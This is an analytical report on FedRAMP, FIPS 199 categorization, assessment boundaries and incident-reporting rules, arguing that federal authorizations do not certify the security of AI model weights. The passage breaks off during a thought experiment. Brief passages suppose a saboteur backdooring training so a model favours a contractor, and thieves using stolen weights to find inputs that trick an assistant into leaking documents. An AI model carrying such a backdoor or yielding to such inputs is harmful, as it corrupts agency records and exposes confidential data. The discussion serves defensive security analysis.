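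As Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the rules, a reportable incident is one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Model weights that a developer made for its whole market are not federal customer data. If an intruder copied the weights but no agency files, this rule would not appear to require the developer to tell FedRAMP or the agencies, and the listing could stay unchanged.

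## The FIPS 199 security category and whose losses it counts

The labels Low, Moderate and High, which FedRAMP dropped in 2026, came from the security category, a rating that each agency gives its own systems based on the estimated harm if their protections failed. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, sets out the method. It applies to all federal information except classified information, and to all federal systems except national security systems.

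The FIPS 199 category of an AI service depends on the information that the agency keeps in the system. A "High" category does not measure the service's defenses or the power of the model, though some readers may take it that way.

### The formula

An agency begins by listing the types of information it handles, such as medical, financial or investigative information. For each type, it estimates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability, and records the three results as a security category (SC):

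SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

The agency rates each impact as low, moderate or high. For confidentiality, it may also enter "not applicable", as with a bus timetable it has already published.

An impact is low if the agency could expect the loss to have a "limited adverse effect on organizational operations, organizational assets, or individuals". The impact is moderate if the effect would be "serious" and high if "severe or catastrophic". NIST illustrates the three levels roughly as follows.

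| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's work | It does its main jobs noticeably less well | It does its main jobs significantly less well | It cannot do one or more of its main jobs |
| Assets and money | Minor damage or loss | Significant damage or loss | Major damage or loss |
| People | Minor harm | Significant harm, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries | Severe harm, including deaths or life-threatening injuries |

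The formula has no term for likelihood, so two systems that hold the same records for the same purpose get the same category, even if one has excellent defenses and the other has almost none. A high category is a reason to demand good security but doesn't show that the system has it. NIST tells agencies to combine the category with information about threats and vulnerabilities when they assess risk.

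### Starting values

Agencies don't have to estimate every impact from scratch, because *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) proposes starting values for the common types of federal information. The guide, part of NIST's Special Publication 800-60, groups information by the government work it supports, such as debt collection, benefits management and disaster relief.

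An agency is supposed to adjust these values to its own circumstances. For example, evaluations of government programs start at low for confidentiality, but Stine and colleagues raise the rating to high where a leak could endanger lives and change it to "not applicable" once the agency has made the evaluations public. They also warn auditors against using the values as a definitive checklist.

### From three values to one level

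Most systems hold several types of information. For each of the three properties, the system takes the highest value among its types, which NIST calls the high water mark. A system's confidentiality value cannot be "not applicable". It must be at least low, because even a public website has passwords and settings to protect.

NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, then reduces the three values to a single level:

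system level = the highest of (confidentiality, integrity, availability)

A system's impact level (low, moderate or high) is the highest of its three values. The agency must set this level before it chooses safeguards, because the level determines which of NIST's three control baselines, or minimum sets of safeguards, the agency starts from.

NIST justifies the rule by pointing out that a failure in one property usually affects the others. An intruder who steals an administrator's password has breached confidentiality and can then use the password to alter records or shut the system down.

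However, the single level does not show which property produced it. One worked example in FIPS 199 is a control system that distributes electricity to a large military installation. Its sensor readings need no secrecy, but false or missing readings could be disastrous, so integrity and availability are both high. The plant's managers set confidentiality at only moderate, but the system is still high-impact overall. A theft of model weights is a loss of confidentiality, so anyone worried about theft would need to see all three values, because "high-impact" gives only the largest.

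### One assistant, three uses

Suppose a federal wildlife agency licenses an AI assistant, and the developer never changes the model. The agency's press office is the first to use it, for drafting notices about road closures and public meetings. Stine and colleagues give official information of this kind a starting value of low for all three properties. The agency sees no reason to change them:

SC notices = {(confidentiality, low), (integrity, low), (availability, low)}

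The system is low-impact, but public information can be rated higher. In one of NIST's examples, an organization rates the public information on its web server moderate for integrity and availability. If the wildlife agency's notices included evacuation orders during forest fires, a false notice could kill someone, and the agency would have to rate integrity high.

A few months later, the personnel office starts using the assistant to summarize employees' files. The guide's starting values for pay, benefits and performance reviews are all low, but the files also contain names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. These fall under a separate type, personal identity and authentication information, which starts at moderate for all three properties. The system takes the higher values and becomes moderate-impact.

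Finally, the agency's investigators add case files on poaching gangs, including the names of informants. An example in FIPS 199 rates extremely sensitive investigative information high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. That rating fits here, because a gang that learned an informant's name might kill him.

| Information added | Its category (confidentiality, integrity, availability) | The system's category | The system's level |
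|---|---|---|---|
| Public notices | Low, low, low | Low, low, low | Low |
| Personnel files | Moderate, moderate, moderate | Moderate, moderate, moderate | Moderate |
| Investigators' case files | High, moderate, moderate | High, moderate, moderate | High |

The system's impact level has risen from low to high while the model's weights have stayed the same. A thief who copied the weights in the first month would have the same model as one who copied them in the last month. If the investigators moved their case files elsewhere, the impact level would return to moderate, again with no change in the model.

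A model's abilities can affect the category indirectly. If an agency lets a capable assistant handle case files but limits a less capable one to notices, better models would tend to end up in higher-rated systems. But the agency may choose to assign them differently.

### A powerful model on harmless data

Suppose a federal museum buys access to the most capable model on the market and uses it only to shorten exhibit labels. The labels are rated low for confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the museum's system is low-impact. But a criminal who stole the model's weights could use them to help break into a hospital's network, which could badly hurt patients without affecting the labels.

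Meanwhile, a police office sorts informants' reports with a small model whose weights anyone can download. Its system is high-impact, although a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weights. A reader who used the two categories to judge which model would be more dangerous if misused would choose the wrong one.

In a footnote to FIPS 199, NIST acknowledges that running programs also need protection and could have their own categories, but for simplicity it assumes that the categories of the information in a system adequately represent the worst case for the whole system. This was sensible in 2004, when a thief who broke into a payroll system wanted the bank details and had little use for the payroll program. The assumption can easily be wrong for a highly capable AI model, because losing the model may be far more dangerous than losing anything the agency types into it.

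Strictly speaking, weights are data that a program uses, so an agency might instead treat them as "system information", NIST's term for things like password files and routing tables. NIST requires agencies to protect system information at the level of the most sensitive user information in the system. In the museum's system, that is an exhibit label, so this classification would add little protection for the weights.

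### Whose operations, assets and individuals?

The definitions refer to "organizational" operations and assets, meaning the agency's, so a developer's lost sales do not count. Radack (2004), in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, a NIST bulletin that explained the new standard, lists agency assets and agency operations, including the agency's mission, functions, image and reputation.

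The word "individuals" has no such limit. NIST mentions loss of privacy as one harm to individuals, which suggests it means the people described in the agency's records, but the wording does not exclude a hospital patient harmed by a criminal with a stolen model. NIST also tells agencies to apply the definitions in the context of "the overall national interest". The museum could cite both passages and rate its system high because of the model. FIPS 199 probably allows this, since the managers in the power plant example raised confidentiality from low to moderate because they worried someone might learn how the system worked.

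Still, the narrower reading fits the method better. The agency starts from its own information and asks what would happen if that information leaked, changed or became unavailable. A leak of exhibit labels does not endanger a hospital patient. The developer has the weights whether or not the museum subscribes, so the museum would be rating a danger it did not create and could not end by canceling. And if theft of the model counted, every agency that used the model would have to rate its system high, even for exhibit labels. Radack described the standard as a way for agencies to set priorities among their systems, which they could not do if every system were rated high.

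The museum's authorizing official can still consider the wider danger, because the definition of an authorization to operate, unlike the impact definitions in FIPS 199, includes risk to other organizations and the nation. An official who worries about the model may therefore refuse to authorize a low-impact system.

### When the vendor's loss reaches the agency

Harm to a developer may also harm an agency that depends on it. Suppose criminals steal a model's weights and sell cheap access to the copy. The developer loses its customers and closes, and an agency that used the model to process disaster claims can no longer pay them on time. This loss of availability harms both the agency and the disaster victims.

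But the agency should already have counted that harm when it rated availability. The rating required it to estimate the harm if the assistant stopped working, which is the same whether the cause is a theft, a flood or a bankruptcy. The possibility of theft makes an outage somewhat more likely, so it belongs in the agency's risk assessment, but it does not change the category.

The same reasoning applies if a thief studies the stolen weights to find inputs that trick the assistant into revealing the agency's documents. The theft raises the chance of a leak whose impact the agency has already rated. The agency's reputation might also suffer if the public learned that its supplier had lost a dangerous model. This harm counts under Radack's reading, but for most agencies it would probably be limited, which is a low impact under FIPS 199.

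A developer's loss affects the category more directly when the agency itself holds the developer's secrets. The legal definition of confidentiality includes protecting proprietary information. Stine and colleagues noted that laws forbid the unauthorized disclosure of trade secrets, and they generally gave such secrets a moderate rating for confidentiality. If a developer gave an agency a copy of its weights for testing, the agency could reasonably start with a moderate rating. It might then raise the rating, since Stine and colleagues were considering trade secrets in general and a stolen model might lead to deaths. The weights would affect the category in this case because the agency held them. They would also affect it if the agency owned them and they were federal information.

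### Why FedRAMP gave up the impact levels

FIPS 200 requires each agency to determine the impact level of its own systems. A cloud provider cannot know in advance whether a customer will use its service for exhibit labels or informants' names. FedRAMP cited the FIPS 200 requirement when it replaced the old levels with certification classes.

In its guide for agencies, FedRAMP says that the classes do not replace the agency's categorization. It tells agencies to rate their systems and select safeguards before comparing services, and not to start by copying a provider's safeguards.

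The wildlife agency must therefore rate its system high once the case files arrive, whatever the assistant's class, and decide whether the evidence in the provider's package is good enough for that use. The museum's system stays low even if its assistant is in Class D, the highest. OpenAI's Marketplace listing still has "Moderate" in parentheses after "Class C", but that does not indicate the level of any agency's system.

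### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

NIST does not appear to have revised FIPS 199. Its page for the standard lists only the February 2004 version. I found no announcement of a revision to FIPS 199, FIPS 200 or Special Publication 800-60 in NIST's *News & Updates* for 2025 or in its announcements from May to early November 2026.

NIST has been revising Special Publication 800-60 for longer. Its *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), an initial working draft, proposed to cover privacy more fully and to update the list of information types, partly to match the National Archives' registry of sensitive but unclassified information. The draft left out the starting values, which NIST planned to add later. *NIST Updates* (Takamura, 2026), a set of slides for federal security staff from April 2026, listed the new version of the volume that contains those values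 as upcoming and announced that NIST had released the existing version as a dataset. Agencies therefore still seem to be using the 2008 values, and neither of the draft's two proposed changes would require them to count a developer's losses.

NIST has addressed AI in other documents. In August 2025 it released a concept paper on adapting its catalog of safeguards to AI systems, and in July 2026 it released a draft analysis of security in AI data centers. An agency may eventually use such work to choose safeguards for a system that runs a model, but it will still rate the system using FIPS 199, which dates from 2004.

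## The assessment boundary and where copies of model weights lie

An AI developer keeps copies of its model's weights in many places, and an assessor who examines its federal service looks at only some of those places. The assessment boundary, meaning the systems, people and procedures that the assessment covers, determines which ones. FedRAMP sets this boundary for cloud services through a rule called the Minimum Assessment Scope. The rule does not mention model weights, so one has to apply it to each copy to determine whether that copy falls inside the boundary.

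### The two-part test

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to identify every "information resource" that meets at least one of two conditions:

1. The resource is likely to handle federal customer data.
2. The resource is likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the federal customer data in the service.

Together, these resources make up the "cloud service offering", which is what FedRAMP certifies.

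FedRAMP defines several of these words in its own list of terms. An information resource can be a server, a program, a piece of information, an employee, a policy or a sum of money. To "handle" information means to do anything with it, including displaying or deleting it. FedRAMP defines "likely" as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context" and sets no numerical threshold. Federal customer data is data that an agency owns and supplies to the service.

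The first condition is usually easy to apply, since any machine that an agency's files pass through is in scope. The second brings in people and things that never touch a file. A guard at the data center doesn't read agency documents, but he could let in someone who steals the drives, so he and the procedures he follows are probably in scope. Because both conditions concern the agency's data, even a developer's most valuable resource may fall outside the boundary if losing it wouldn't harm agencies' data.

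FedRAMP used to call the provider's scope a "boundary", the same term agencies use for their own authorizations. In an April 2025 proposal, FedRAMP (2025) argued that the shared term caused confusion, because the boundary of an agency's authorization to operate always includes resources on the agency's side. The drafting assistant's federal customer, for example, has its own logins and network to authorize. The agency's boundary therefore covers more than the provider's scope, but the extra part is in the agency's offices, not the developer's research labs.

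Early versions of the rule also tested for "federal information" instead of "federal customer data". FedRAMP switched terms in October 2025, and an earlier version of the rule, FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025), lists the switch among several changes with no substantive effect. That seems right for ordinary model weights, because the first release, FedRAMP's *20x Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025), already noted that federal information typically excludes what a provider produces outside a government contract.

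### Who draws the boundary

The provider decides what belongs to the offering and documents the decision in its certification package. Schellman, a firm that performs such assessments, says FedRAMP never finished its earlier draft guidance on boundaries because those involved could not agree on how much protection different types of data needed. The 2026 rules avoided the disagreement by leaving the scoping to the provider. Schellman adds that FedRAMP does not want providers to spend time and money hardening services that neither handle federal data nor could affect it.

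FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires providers in Classes B to D to have an independent assessment of all applicable FedRAMP rules at least once a year. Assessors must examine the safeguards themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. The provider may use representative samples. Separate FedRAMP guidance tells assessors to stay independent enough of the provider to challenge its claims.

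Assessors check whether a provider has followed the scope rule, so they should notice if it has left out a server full of agency documents. They would find it harder to dispute a provider's opinion that some remote system is not "likely" to affect those documents. And if a provider leaves out a research server that has no connection to its federal service, it has applied the rule correctly, so the assessor has no grounds to object.

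A developer can describe the defenses around its research servers in a supplement to the package, but it must clearly mark this material and keep it separate, and FedRAMP doesn't certify the resources described there. An agency that finds a description of weight security in a certified provider's package should therefore check whether that description is in the supplement.

The rule does not yet bind every provider. New 20x certifications have had to follow it since July 4, 2026. Holders of the older Rev5 certifications have been able to adopt it since January 2026 and must do so from January 1, 2027. They have a grace period until the first independent assessment they start after that date, so some will keep their old boundaries well into 2027. In the 2025 version of the rule, FedRAMP planned for the Marketplace to show which services had switched.

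### Uses outside FedRAMP

The two-part test does not apply to uses of an AI service that fall outside FedRAMP. According to FedRAMP's scope guidance, only the agency can decide whether its use of a service is covered. The exclusions include social media, search engines, systems that serve a single agency, services that supply commercial information without collecting federal information, and services whose compromise would pose a negligible risk. FedRAMP's board can exclude other categories if the government's chief information officer agrees.

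FedRAMP groups public chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok with search engines, as long as staff give them only public or non-sensitive information. Similarly, FedRAMP covers coding assistants that work on an agency's private code but not those that work on its public code. The same model may be used in both cases, so an agency can use a very capable model through a service that FedRAMP has never reviewed, provided staff enter only public or non-sensitive information.

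### Eight places where weights lie

Suppose a developer trains one general-purpose model, keeps customers' data out of its training, and sells the model both to the public and to federal agencies. During training, it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive stages. It runs the finished model on inference servers, which answer customers' requests, and reserves some of these servers for agencies. The table applies the two-part test to each place where the developer keeps weights. The verdicts are interpretations, since FedRAMP has no such list.

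| Place | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Probably out | No agency data enters it, though sabotage during training could reach agencies later |
| Checkpoint storage | Mostly out | The same reason applies, but a folder that supplies the federal servers is probably in |
| Research servers | Out | The experiments neither use agency data nor change the federal service |
| Staff laptops | Out for researchers, in for those who run the federal service | An administrator's laptop can open or alter the federal servers |
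| Commercial inference servers | Out, if they are truly separate | Agencies' requests never pass through them |
| Federal inference servers | In | They handle agencies' requests, and tampering with the weights could corrupt the results |
| Backups | In if the developer would restore the federal service from them, otherwise out | Losing the only spare copy could keep the service offline, but an archive of old models has no such effect |
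| A partner's cloud | Depends on what the partner runs | The copy matters to the test only if it serves agencies |

Only the federal inference servers are in scope without qualification, but a thief who copies the finished weights from a research server gets the same model that the federal servers run.

The training cluster is the hardest place to classify. A saboteur could alter the training so that the model gives a favorable answer whenever a document mentions a certain contractor. The flaw would pass into every copy of the weights, including the federal one. An agency's assistant using that copy might then damage federal customer data directly if it can edit files. An assessor could therefore argue that the cluster meets the second condition.

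The developer could reply that such sabotage is possible but unlikely, and that it tests each model before release. It could also point out that FedRAMP wrote the rule to help providers draw narrow boundaries and avoid unnecessary review. The developer would probably win this argument. Even if it lost, the assessor's concern would be tampering, so the developer would have to show that nobody could secretly change the weights during training. It could do that without showing that nobody could copy them.

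Whether a copy in a partner's cloud is in scope depends on how the cloud is used. Copies on machines the developer rents to run its federal service are in scope, while copies on machines it rents for research are out of scope, as they would be on its own research servers. FedRAMP's 2025 proposal would have limited the assessment of a certified partner to how the developer configures and uses the partner's service, while an uncertified partner would have been examined more fully. The 2026 rule instead requires the developer to document how and why it uses the partner's resources and what it does to limit the effect on federal customer data. If the partner sells the model to agencies as part of its own service, as Amazon does with OpenAI's models, the copy is part of the partner's offering and falls under the partner's certification.

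OpenAI is an example of the split between federal and commercial servers. Its help page for federal customers lists all the "flagship" GPT models that commercial customers can use through the API, so copies of the same weights presumably serve both groups. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists FedRAMP only for the two government products, and lists the commercial versions under other audits, such as SOC 2, a common private audit of a company's controls.

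OpenAI describes additional access restrictions for the federal versions, but neither these restrictions nor the separate address for API requests proves that federal customers have separate machines. If federal and commercial requests share any servers, those servers are in scope. OpenAI directs agencies to its Trust Portal for the document that sets out the scope.

### The copy on the federal server

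The federal inference server is the clearest example of weights being in scope. When the government lawyer asks for a summary of a contract, the server holds the contract and the weights in memory at the same time. The server meets the first condition because it handles federal customer data.

The file of weights also meets the second condition by itself. If an intruder alters the weights, the model may leave a penalty clause out of the summary, and the agency's records will be wrong once the lawyer saves it. If the intruder deletes the weights, the service stops. An assessor therefore has good reason to ask who can change or delete the file.

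Now suppose the intruder copies the file and changes nothing. The developer has lost a secret, but all three protections for the federal customer data remain intact. Under the test, the secrecy of the weights matters only if losing it would affect that data.

Stolen weights can help a thief trick the assistant into revealing an agency's documents, but this danger is a weak reason to treat keeping the weights secret as essential. An agency can use a service that runs a model with published weights, and the service can still protect the agency's documents by controlling who may open them.

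An assessor can therefore examine one file closely for integrity and hardly at all for confidentiality. Suppose two release managers can change the weights, and forty engineers can read them because they sometimes need them to investigate faults. Before loading the weights, the server checks a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the file's contents that in practice would change if the file were altered. The file is well protected against tampering, but an intruder could use any of the forty engineers' accounts to steal it. The test gives the assessor a reason to ask about tampering but not, in most cases, about theft.

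Under the rule, the provider must document the security category of each resource or set of resources in the offering, and the categories may vary with the information that the resource handles or affects. The developer could therefore properly document a moderate rating for the integrity of the weights and a low one for their confidentiality.

Some safeguards on the server will protect the weights anyway. For a Rev5 certification in Class C, the yearly assessment must include limits on staff privileges, protection of stored information, and a rule that the network blocks any traffic not specifically allowed. Restricting outgoing traffic makes it harder to remove any file from the server, including a model. But the forty engineers may have permission to read the weights, and these safeguards do not stop people from using permission they already have.

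### Weights that contain or belong to an agency's data

The answer changes when the weights contain an agency's information. Suppose an agency uploads its case files so that the developer can fine-tune the model on them (train it a little further). The case files are federal customer data, so every machine that handles them is in scope, including the part of the training cluster that does the fine-tuning.

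The status of the resulting weights depends partly on the contract. If the contract gives the agency the new weights and the agency stores them in the service, they fit the definition of federal customer data, and the assessment has to cover their secrecy. If the developer keeps ownership, the weights themselves are probably not federal customer data. But they may still reveal parts of the case files, so their theft could affect the confidentiality of the agency's data.

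When FedRAMP began prioritizing certain AI services in August 2025, it required their providers to guarantee that "model information from training on customer data" would stay in the customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise. This guarantee protects what a model learns from an agency's data, but not the general-purpose weights that were fine-tuned on that data.

Whether fine-tuning produces another full copy of the model depends on the method. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file. The developer could protect that file as agency property and treat the original as before. Other methods change the original weights throughout, so the agency's version is a complete model, perhaps nearly as capable in general use as the one the developer sells to everyone. Keeping the agency's version secret would then protect one full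 copy of a valuable model, while the original stayed on the research servers. This case does not seem to arise in OpenAI's federal service at present. OpenAI promises not to train on customers' data there, and its list of available API methods does not include fine-tuning.

A model may also memorize passages from its training data and repeat them later. If it memorized a report that an agency had published on the web, the boundary doesn't change, because the report was never secret and the developer did not get it from a customer. But if the developer breaks its promise and trains its next model on agencies' requests, the weights may contain pieces of federal customer data, and any copy of them could leak it. Research servers, laptops and archives that used to be out of scope could then fall inside the boundary. A provider that wants a small boundary therefore has a practical reason, apart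 from any promise, to keep agencies' data out of its training.

### Weights on an agency's machines, and a signing key

An agency may prefer to run a model itself. FedRAMP excludes software that a provider delivers for an agency to install on its own systems, because such software is not a cloud service. The exception is software that the provider shares responsibility for operating. If the agency installs the model on cloud machines that it rents and manages, FedRAMP's scope includes the host's cloud service but not the model software.

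The agency still needs an authorization to operate its own system, and its official should consider how that system protects the developer's file. That authorization covers the agency's copy, but the developer's other copies are on machines that neither the agency's official nor FedRAMP has any reason to examine for this arrangement.

A vendor's signing key is a small secret file that a login system uses to stamp the passes it issues. Other servers accept any pass with a valid stamp. Like the model weights, the key belongs to the vendor and contains no agency documents. But anyone who copies it can forge a pass to an agency's account and read everything inside. Intruders have stolen keys of this kind from a vendor.

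The key is in scope, even if the vendor keeps it on an office computer far from the federal servers, because its secrecy protects federal customer data. Copying the key gives access to the agency's files, which copying the weights ordinarily does not do. This difference, rather than ownership or location, distinguishes the key from the weights.

### Would a theft of weights be reportable?

FedRAMP uses the broad legal definition of an "incident", which includes any event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. A theft of weights is an incident under this definition, but FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) requires incidents to be reported only if federal customer data has lost, or is likely to lose, confidentiality or integrity.

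That leaves out a theft from a research server that holds no agency data. A theft from a federal inference server would usually be reportable, because an intruder with enough access to copy the weights could probably also read the requests passing through that machine. Unless the provider can show otherwise, federal customer data is "likely" to be affected in FedRAMP's sense. But if an employee copies the weights from a storage account that contains no agency material, the developer could reasonably conclude that it need not report the theft, even if that account supplies the weights to the federal servers.

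The deadline for a reportable incident depends on the provider's certification class and on the harm to agencies. A Class C provider has one hour to make its first report if the incident falls in the top three of five harm ratings. It must assume the top rating unless it promptly estimates a lower one. Even the lowest rating describes a noticeable effect on at least one agency, so the scale has no rating for a theft that ruined the developer without affecting any agency.

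The current definition is narrower than the previous one. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that providers no longer have to report a "potential" loss, and Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures*, a law firm's analysis of the proposed change, calls the new trigger "significantly narrower" than the old procedure. Rev5 providers have until June 1, 2027, to finish moving to the new procedure. Until they do, they might still have to report a theft of weights from a federal system as a potential loss.

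### Other reporting duties

Rules other than FedRAMP's could also apply. FedRAMP's May 2026 draft, *Incident Communications Procedures* (2026), would also have had providers notify the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks. The final rule on incident reports omits this step. The step would have made little difference to weights, since the draft used the same test of harm to federal customer data.

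CISA has been preparing a broader rule under a 2022 law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the proposal would give covered companies 72 hours to report a covered incident. It does not depend on federal customer data the way FedRAMP's rule does, so it could apply to a theft of weights if the final text covers both the developer and that kind of incident. Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) reported that the administration was aiming to publish the final rule in September 2026, but warned that further comments or a White House review might delay it.

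California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, counts theft of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2025). According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

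Read literally, that provision does not count a theft as a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt, so the 24-hour deadline would not begin even if the thief seemed about to cause serious harm. Another part of the definition might apply, for example if the developer had also lost control of a model and someone had been injured. Otherwise, the developer might have no duty to tell California about the theft until after an injury, when a warning would be much less useful.

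Other states, foreign governments and securities regulators have their own rules, which a developer would have to check before concluding that it need not disclose a theft. A contract may also require disclosure. An agency that wants to know about a theft of weights could ask for a clause requiring the developer to report one, even if none of the agency's files were involved.

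## The argument that citing an authorization for weight security is a category error

Developers advertise their federal approvals to win government customers, so their announcements are mostly about the customers' work. When OpenAI announced its Moderate authorization in April 2026, it described agencies using AI to translate services and speed up permits. It said the new status would widen such uses, "subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions", and that agency security staff could reuse its assessment materials. OpenAI made no claim in the announcement about the security of its models' weights.

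Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its approvals in much the same way. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced that agencies could use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, for "FedRAMP High workloads" and to process sensitive but unclassified information. Anthropic's *Public Sector FAQs* (2026) answers the question of whether the models themselves are FedRAMP authorized by explaining that FedRAMP certifies cloud services and that "AI models are software components, not cloud services." At that time, Anthropic's main product for businesses, Claude Enterprise, had no FedRAMP authorization, but a separate version, Claude for Government, had one at the High level. That authorization is held through a federal cloud service from the software company Palantir, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* (2026).

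### What developers cite for weight security

Developers usually discuss weight security in other documents. California's SB 53, as reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This duty applies regardless of whose data the weights contain. Anthropic covers weight security in a compliance framework it published in response to the law.

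OpenAI has come closest to citing FedRAMP for weight security. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers a questionnaire for AI companies that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights. OpenAI replied that its security practices were "aligned with recognized frameworks", and named FedRAMP, NIST's catalog of controls, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

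OpenAI's sentence doesn't claim that the government had approved anything. The company wrote it in April 2025, about nine months before the earliest date on its Marketplace listing, to describe its whole security program. For weights in particular, OpenAI mentioned encryption, monitoring, a team that looks for disloyal insiders, and access only for staff whose roles require it. A company can apply FedRAMP's requirements to its research machines without asking FedRAMP to examine the machines, and its weights may well be safer as a result. But outsiders then have only the company's word that it applies them.

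A year later, on May 28, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a month after announcing its FedRAMP approval. The framework's general account of how the company protects "model weights, training data, and customer data" refers to ISO standards and SOC 2 audits, but not to FedRAMP.

Microsoft sells several services with federal approvals, including GCC High, but it doesn't cite them as evidence that its model weights are secure either. The security section of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) takes its good practice from sources such as NIST's catalog and a report on the theft of model weights by the research organization RAND. Amazon's undated *Frontier Model Safety Framework* never mentions FedRAMP. It appeals to Amazon's customer list instead, saying that the security of its cloud is "backed by the trust of our millions of customers", including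 governments. Amazon's answers to the G7 questionnaire, published as its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), refer readers to the same framework.

In these accounts of weight security, none of the three companies offers a federal authorization as proof. The error seems to be mainly the reader's, although loose wording in announcements and the press makes it easy to make. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a notice from Amazon's cloud business, announces that these models "are now FedRAMP High". Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025) likewise lists models "with this FedRAMP authorization". A Microsoft blog post tells federal agencies that AI is "only as trustworthy as the controls that govern it", which for them "means FedRAMP". A quick reader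 could easily conclude that the government has checked the model and everything that protects it.

### The argument

The case against that conclusion has four premises:

1. An ATO is an official's decision to accept the risk of running a particular system.
2. A developer's weights are secure only if every copy of them is secure.
3. The weights are usually not federal information, and most copies lie outside the assessment boundary.
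4. The amount of risk that an official will tolerate for an agency is not a standard for a developer's safeguards.

Therefore neither an ATO nor a FedRAMP certification states or implies that the developer's weights are secure.

NIST's definition of an ATO supplies the first premise. The second follows from the fact that a thief needs only one copy. Suppose a developer keeps six, and that a thief has a 10 percent chance each year of stealing the one on the research server and a 1 percent chance for each of the others, one of which is on the federal server. If the six chances are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is

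1 − (0.99⁵ × 0.90) ≈ 14.4 percent.

If the developer makes the federal copy impossible to steal, the figure falls only to about 13.5 percent. If it instead halves the risk on the research server, the figure falls to about 9.7 percent. These numbers are invented, and in practice the chances are not independent, because one stolen administrator password may give access to several storage locations. But they show that perfectly securing one location can do little to reduce the overall risk when another is weak.

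One objection to the third premise is that federal inference servers also hold the weights, so an assessor who examines those servers is examining the protection of the model. That is true, and if the assessor finds that a stranger could download the weights from a federal server, the weights are insecure, however well the developer guards its laboratory. But finding that nobody could do so does not establish that the weights are secure, because someone might still be able to steal them from the laboratory.

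With Claude for Government, the copy of the model that agencies use may not be on the developer's own machines. Anthropic writes that it hosts the service on its partner's government-authorized infrastructure, separate from commercial customers, while Claude Enterprise runs on Anthropic's own commercial infrastructure. This arrangement doesn't show whether Anthropic guards the copies it keeps well or poorly.

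The fourth premise depends on the difference between tolerating a risk and setting a standard. An official who approves a drafting assistant asks whether faster letters are worth the risk to the agency and the public, while someone writing a standard for weight security has to decide which attackers the safeguards must defeat. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that developers commit to preventing theft by "increasingly sophisticated adversaries" as their models become more dangerous. Microsoft, for example, promises that the security around its high-risk models will hold against most criminal groups and insiders. For critical-risk models, it expects to need physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights. A federal official can sign an ATO without naming any attacker the developer's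 research servers must withstand.

OpenAI also accepts residual risk. Its framework considers severe harms from the development, storage, use or deployment of its models, including contributions to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Accepting that risk is also a decision, and it does not prove that the weights are safe any more than an official's signature does. But OpenAI's decision at least concerns a relevant risk, because it covers storage of the models, while an official who authorizes a tool for answering farmers' letters is not deciding whether to accept that risk.

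### The risk to "the Nation"

By definition, an official who signs an ATO accepts the risk to the agency and also to "other organizations, and the Nation," both of which a stolen model could harm. A critic of the argument may therefore object that the official has to consider the theft of the weights, and that her signature means she found the risk acceptable.

The critic is right that these words allow the official to look beyond her agency. But she accepts only the risk of operating a system, given the safeguards agreed for it. If she refused to sign, the copies in the training cluster, on the research servers and in the developer's archives would remain where they are, and the risk of their theft would not change. Her decision doesn't create that risk, and she has no power to accept it on the country's behalf.

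The authorizing official's decision can create a new danger if the developer puts an extra copy of the weights in a data center to serve her agency, because a spy who could not get into the laboratory might get into the data center. Theft of the weights is then a risk of running the system and could harm the nation, so a careful official should ask about it.

Even then, her signature would not mean a theft was unlikely. As with any other risk, she may sign because the chance is small or because the need is pressing, and she would use the same standard words if she had never thought about the weights.

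If the official had recorded what she found out about the weights and why it satisfied her, her file would be worth reading. But its value would come from her inquiry rather than from the standard phrase, which appears whether or not anyone inquires.

### Two developers with the same authorization

Two thought experiments test the conclusion. In the first, two developers, Alder and Birch, sell equally capable models to the government. They rent the same kind of servers from the same host and configure them identically. The same assessor tests both services and gets the same results. FedRAMP certifies both in Class C, and an agency authorizes both in letters that differ only in the company's name.

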